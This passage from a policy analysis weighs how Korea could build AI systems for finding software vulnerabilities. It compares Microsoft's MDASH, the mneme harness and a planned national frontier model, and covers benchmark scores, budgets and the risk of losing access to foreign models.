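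MDASH gives these jobs to different models. A top model does the hardest reasoning, a smaller and cheaper one handles much of the debating, and a second top model gives an independent opinion. If the debaters cannot refute an auditor's finding, the system treats it as more credible. Engineers can try a new model by changing one setting and keep everything else, including plugins containing knowledge from human experts that the models lack. A Korean system could have a plugin for the government's standard software framework, which would stay useful even as the leading model changed.

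One flaw that MDASH found shows why comparing different parts of the code matters. It was in a Windows service that sets up encrypted connections, and an attacker could trigger it with two network packets and no password. The faulty logic ran through six files, so no single file revealed it. The developers had handled the same situation correctly elsewhere in the program, which made the missing step visible.

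### What MDASH has achieved

In May 2026 Microsoft credited MDASH with helping to find 16 new Windows flaws, four of them critical. In Microsoft's tests, the system found all 21 flaws that staff had planted in a practice driver and raised no false alarms. On old versions of two Windows components, it found 96% of the 28 flaws that Microsoft had confirmed in one over five years, and all seven in the other.

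The practice driver is better evidence than the old flaws because Microsoft had never published its code, so the models could not have learned the answers. But it is only one small program. Microsoft warns that the results on old flaws do not predict how many future ones MDASH will find. The 16 new flaws are the most convincing result because they were in heavily reviewed software that people use.

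MDASH's scores on the CyberGym benchmark help to separate the contribution of the models from that of the system around them.

| Version of MDASH | CyberGym score |
|---|---|
| May 2026, generally available models | 88.45% |
| June, same models, rebuilt system | 96.5%, counting any crash |
| June, newer models tried on the missed tasks | 97.8% to 98.1%, projected, counting any crash |
| August, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash with GPT-5.4 | 95.95%, counting any crash |

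Microsoft attributes the June gain entirely to the rebuilt system, because it deliberately kept the models the same (*Beyond the benchmark*, 2026). The May score may follow a stricter rule, in which case the true gain was smaller. MDASH still missed 52 tasks. It failed to build a working proof in 34, wrongly rejected the right finding in ten, and never found the flaw in eight.

Newer models then solved 19 to 23 of those 52, depending on which model built the proofs. That is a large share of the hardest cases, but it adds less than two percentage points to the total. CyberGym scores have little room left to rise, so these figures probably understate the value of upgrading.

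### The small model inside MDASH

MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, the specialised model that Microsoft added in the summer, is the closest foreign counterpart to the Korean project. According to Microsoft's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash Model Card* (2026), it has 137 billion parameters and uses 5 billion of them at a time. Microsoft made it by fine-tuning a programming model, and customers can use it only inside MDASH.

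The rebuilt MDASH system had already scored 96.5% on CyberGym in June without the small model, so the model card's claim that the small model raised the score from 88.4% to 95.95% is misleading. The small model's clear benefit was the lower price that Suleyman and Gallot reported.

On its own, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash is weak at attack. It scored zero in all three parts of ExploitGym, a test of writing working attacks, and 0.314 on CVEBench, which uses flaws in web applications. Microsoft trained it to refuse offensive work, which may partly explain these scores. They still suggest that a modest specialised model can be valuable as one of several models but a poor choice as the whole defence.

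Korean public bodies could fit a model of this size on a single B200 GPU at 8 bits per parameter, while a 700-billion-parameter model needs at least four. The consortium could train a similar small model for routine scanning and keep the two large ones for difficult cases.

In Microsoft's arrangement, the hardest work still goes to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, as the technology news site The Decoder pointed out when Microsoft launched the small model. If Korea copied this design, it would send its hardest cases to a model abroad and lose that model if access were cut off, a risk Microsoft hardly has to consider.

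### A Korean system on an American model

Korea already has a strong system of this kind, mneme, built by a team of five researchers at Soongsil University's AI safety research centre. Its agents split the work of reading code, forming different theories about a flaw and testing inputs. They share a structured memory of earlier analyses, including why flaws arise, how file formats work and what to try after a failure.

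방 reported that Mneme solved 91.0% of CyberGym's tasks with one attempt at each. That matched the best public score, held by MDASH, when the evaluation ended on 13 July. TrendAI has since passed both.

Mneme runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 66.6% in CyberGym's common set-up. Mneme shows that Koreans can build a leading harness, but the complete system depends on an American supplier. Choi Dae-seon, who heads the centre, does not see this as a reason to abandon the national model. He calls a base model the essential starting point, and thinks a Korean one with a good harness could reach a world-class level in a specialised field sooner than Korea could win a race to build the largest models.

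LG's target makes his idea easy to test. LG wants its attack model to score about 67.6% on CyberGym, one point more than Opus 4.6 scored without mneme. If mneme helped LG's model as much as it helped Opus, the two together would score about 92%. It might help less, because the researchers developed mneme with Claude, and two models with the same score can fail in different ways. But they could run EXAONE in mneme now, before its security training, to measure how much of the gain carries over to a Korean model.

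### A frontier model

The best argument for a Korean frontier model is that much of Mythos's hacking skill comes from its general ability. A Korean frontier model would also give every later security model a better base, and help industry and public services.

In July, Bae estimated that a Mythos-class model would need about 10,000 of Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin GPUs, at a hardware cost of roughly 3.5 trillion won. Lee reported that Korean developers were then receiving support equivalent to about 500 to 735 GPUs. Bae's estimate is 14 to 20 times that number, and each of the new chips is also faster.

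On 2 July the ministry said that nobody had settled on 5 trillion won or 10,000 GPUs, according to 이데일리's *과기부 “5조원·GPU 1만개는 너무 앞선 얘기…프론티어 AI 위해 선택과 집중 필요* (2026). On 25 August Bae told the cabinet that Korea would attempt a top-tier model in 2027. A week later the cabinet approved a draft budget with 3.85 trillion won for the GPUs and 800 billion won for about a trillion tokens of high-quality data, according to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*.

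The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December by 181 votes to 34, with 36 abstentions (박, 2026, *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증*). The budget kept the ministry's AI spending at 9.4 trillion won. About 4.6 trillion of that is for the GPUs, data and talent behind the top-tier model (김, 2026, *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요*). Other reports round this up to 4.7 trillion.

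The GPU budget works out to 385 million won per chip. That is nearly eight times the B200 price implied by 장's valuation of Naver's cluster, though the budget probably covers servers and networking too. The government expects to pay about 800 won per thousand tokens of data (roughly two pages of text).

*Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that the ministry wants to invest the money as equity, so that the public shares in any profit, and that participating companies have to match it. Ryu Je-myung, the second vice science minister, said companies in the independent foundation model programme had told the ministry that competing at the frontier would require pooling resources.

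Pooling also concentrates the benefits. 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정* reported that an opposition lawmaker, Park Jeong-ha, warned of a monopoly built with 5 trillion won of public money and 11 trillion from private investors. Bae replied that for this reason the ministry had dropped its first plan, to give the work to the independent programme's two finalists, and would hold a separate competition instead. The ministry had not decided whether to set up a company.

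The planning has looked hurried for a project of this size. At an earlier hearing, Bae said he had proposed the project himself and that some discussions had no finished minutes, according to 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의*. In mid-October, 유 (2026), in *4.7조 쏟는 프론티어 AI, 청사진은 아직···기업 참여 유인 어디에*, criticised the lack of clear selection criteria and terms of support.

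A more basic problem is that Ryu's project aims to compete with the leading Chinese open models, which Korea can already download. If it succeeds, Korea will have spent trillions of won on a model of similar ability that it controls. That may be worth it if China stops publishing its best models, as Bae fears it might. But the model alone would not put Korean defenders level with attackers who use the best American models.

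A frontier model would also fall under stricter rules than the security models. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, 10,000 Vera Rubins would reach the AI Basic Act's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations in about 129 days, even if each were no faster than a B200. The developer would then have to assess and reduce risks as the act requires.

### If foreign access ends

A mixed system could have kept running mneme after the American order of June 2026, because the order did not affect Opus 4.6.

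If Washington barred every American model, the system would need replacements that had already been downloaded and tested. Chinese open models could fill much of the gap, as NSFOCUS's CyberGym results with GLM-5.2 suggest. The case for a Korean model then depends on whether agencies can trust Chinese models and count on getting new versions. An agency that defends itself against Chinese hacking groups has reason to be wary of a Chinese model, even on a closed network, and a downloaded copy won't improve if its developer stops releasing updates.

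The Korean security model is therefore a useful backup even if it is weaker than GLM-5.3, provided agencies have installed it and practised using it. They could switch off all foreign models for a day and measure what the remaining system finds. A Korean frontier model would be a stronger backup, but it will not exist for some time, and Korea would still need American chips to train its successor.

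### If the data are secret

Agencies can't use foreign online models for classified data, so for this work the mixed system can include only models that an agency can run itself. The security model has its clearest advantage here, especially if the consortium produces a compressed version that small agencies can afford. A frontier model could also run on Korean machines, but it may be too large for most closed networks.

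Not everything an agency needs to check is secret. The district office's website might use a public software library. A mixed system could send the library to the best foreign model and keep the office's own code and logs on a local one. This would give better results on the shared code, where one flaw can affect hundreds of agencies. It would also require a reliable rule for sorting the material, because one mistake could send a list of unrepaired flaws abroad.

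### If a better foreign model appears

A mixed system gains the most when a new model is released, because its engineers can test the model that same week. The consortium would need months of training to bring its own models up to the same level. A Korean frontier model would face the same problem at much greater cost, since staying at the frontier means paying for another generation of chips and data soon after the first.

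Microsoft argues that the lasting advantage lies in the system around the model, though it sells such a system and so has a commercial interest in that view. In the British tests described earlier, GPT-6 Astra broke into a network that GPT-5.6 Sol never could, which suggests that a good harness helps but sometimes a better model is needed. This strengthens Kim's case for being able to replace models quickly, and makes it less likely that a good Korean harness can make up indefinitely for an old model.

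Britain also shows that a government can build a domestic model and still use foreign ones. Park reported that Britain, Japan, Canada and several European Union governments are investing in their own models. But Britain learned how far attackers' tools had advanced by testing OpenAI's models, which it could do because it had access to them and a skilled institute ready to test them.

### If the attacker has the best AI

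Kim wrote that the country should aim to protect its core systems even when the strongest attacker uses the strongest AI. None of the three approaches guarantees that. The Korean security model will probably be well behind the best models when the project ends. The frontier project aims to match Chinese open models, which are months behind the best models. Even a mixed system can use only the models that suppliers agree to provide.

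Defenders have advantages that a benchmark for attackers leaves out. They can read their own source code and logs, test a copy of their system every night and repair what they find, so a somewhat weaker model may be enough to fix vulnerabilities before attackers exploit them. In normal times, a system that combines Korean and foreign models would give Korean defenders the best chance of this, because it can use the strongest model they are allowed to have. The Korean model would add knowledge of local software and be available where foreign models cannot be used.

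### Dividing the money

Cancelling the security model would free very little for Kim's mixed system. The government supports the consortium with GPU time, which cannot be used to pay engineers or foreign suppliers, and Naver Cloud provides most of the GPUs. Similar support could still help the mixed system, since the ministry's 256 B200s could run 32 copies of a model the size of GLM-5.3, one on each eight-GPU server.

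One per cent of the frontier project's 4.7 trillion won is 47 billion won, more than the estimated value of all the GPU time the security project will receive. That money could pay for a harness that works with any model, plugins for Korean government software, and access to foreign models for agencies whose data allow it. Losing 1% of its funding seems unlikely to determine whether the frontier model succeeds.

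Ko Byung-chul, a computer engineering professor at Keimyung University, told 김 that the government should announce early how it will distribute GPUs and reserve some of them for smaller companies and university laboratories. That would particularly suit work on harnesses. Mneme's five researchers matched Microsoft's score without training a base model, and a similar team would need only a few servers to try the same approach with Korean base models.
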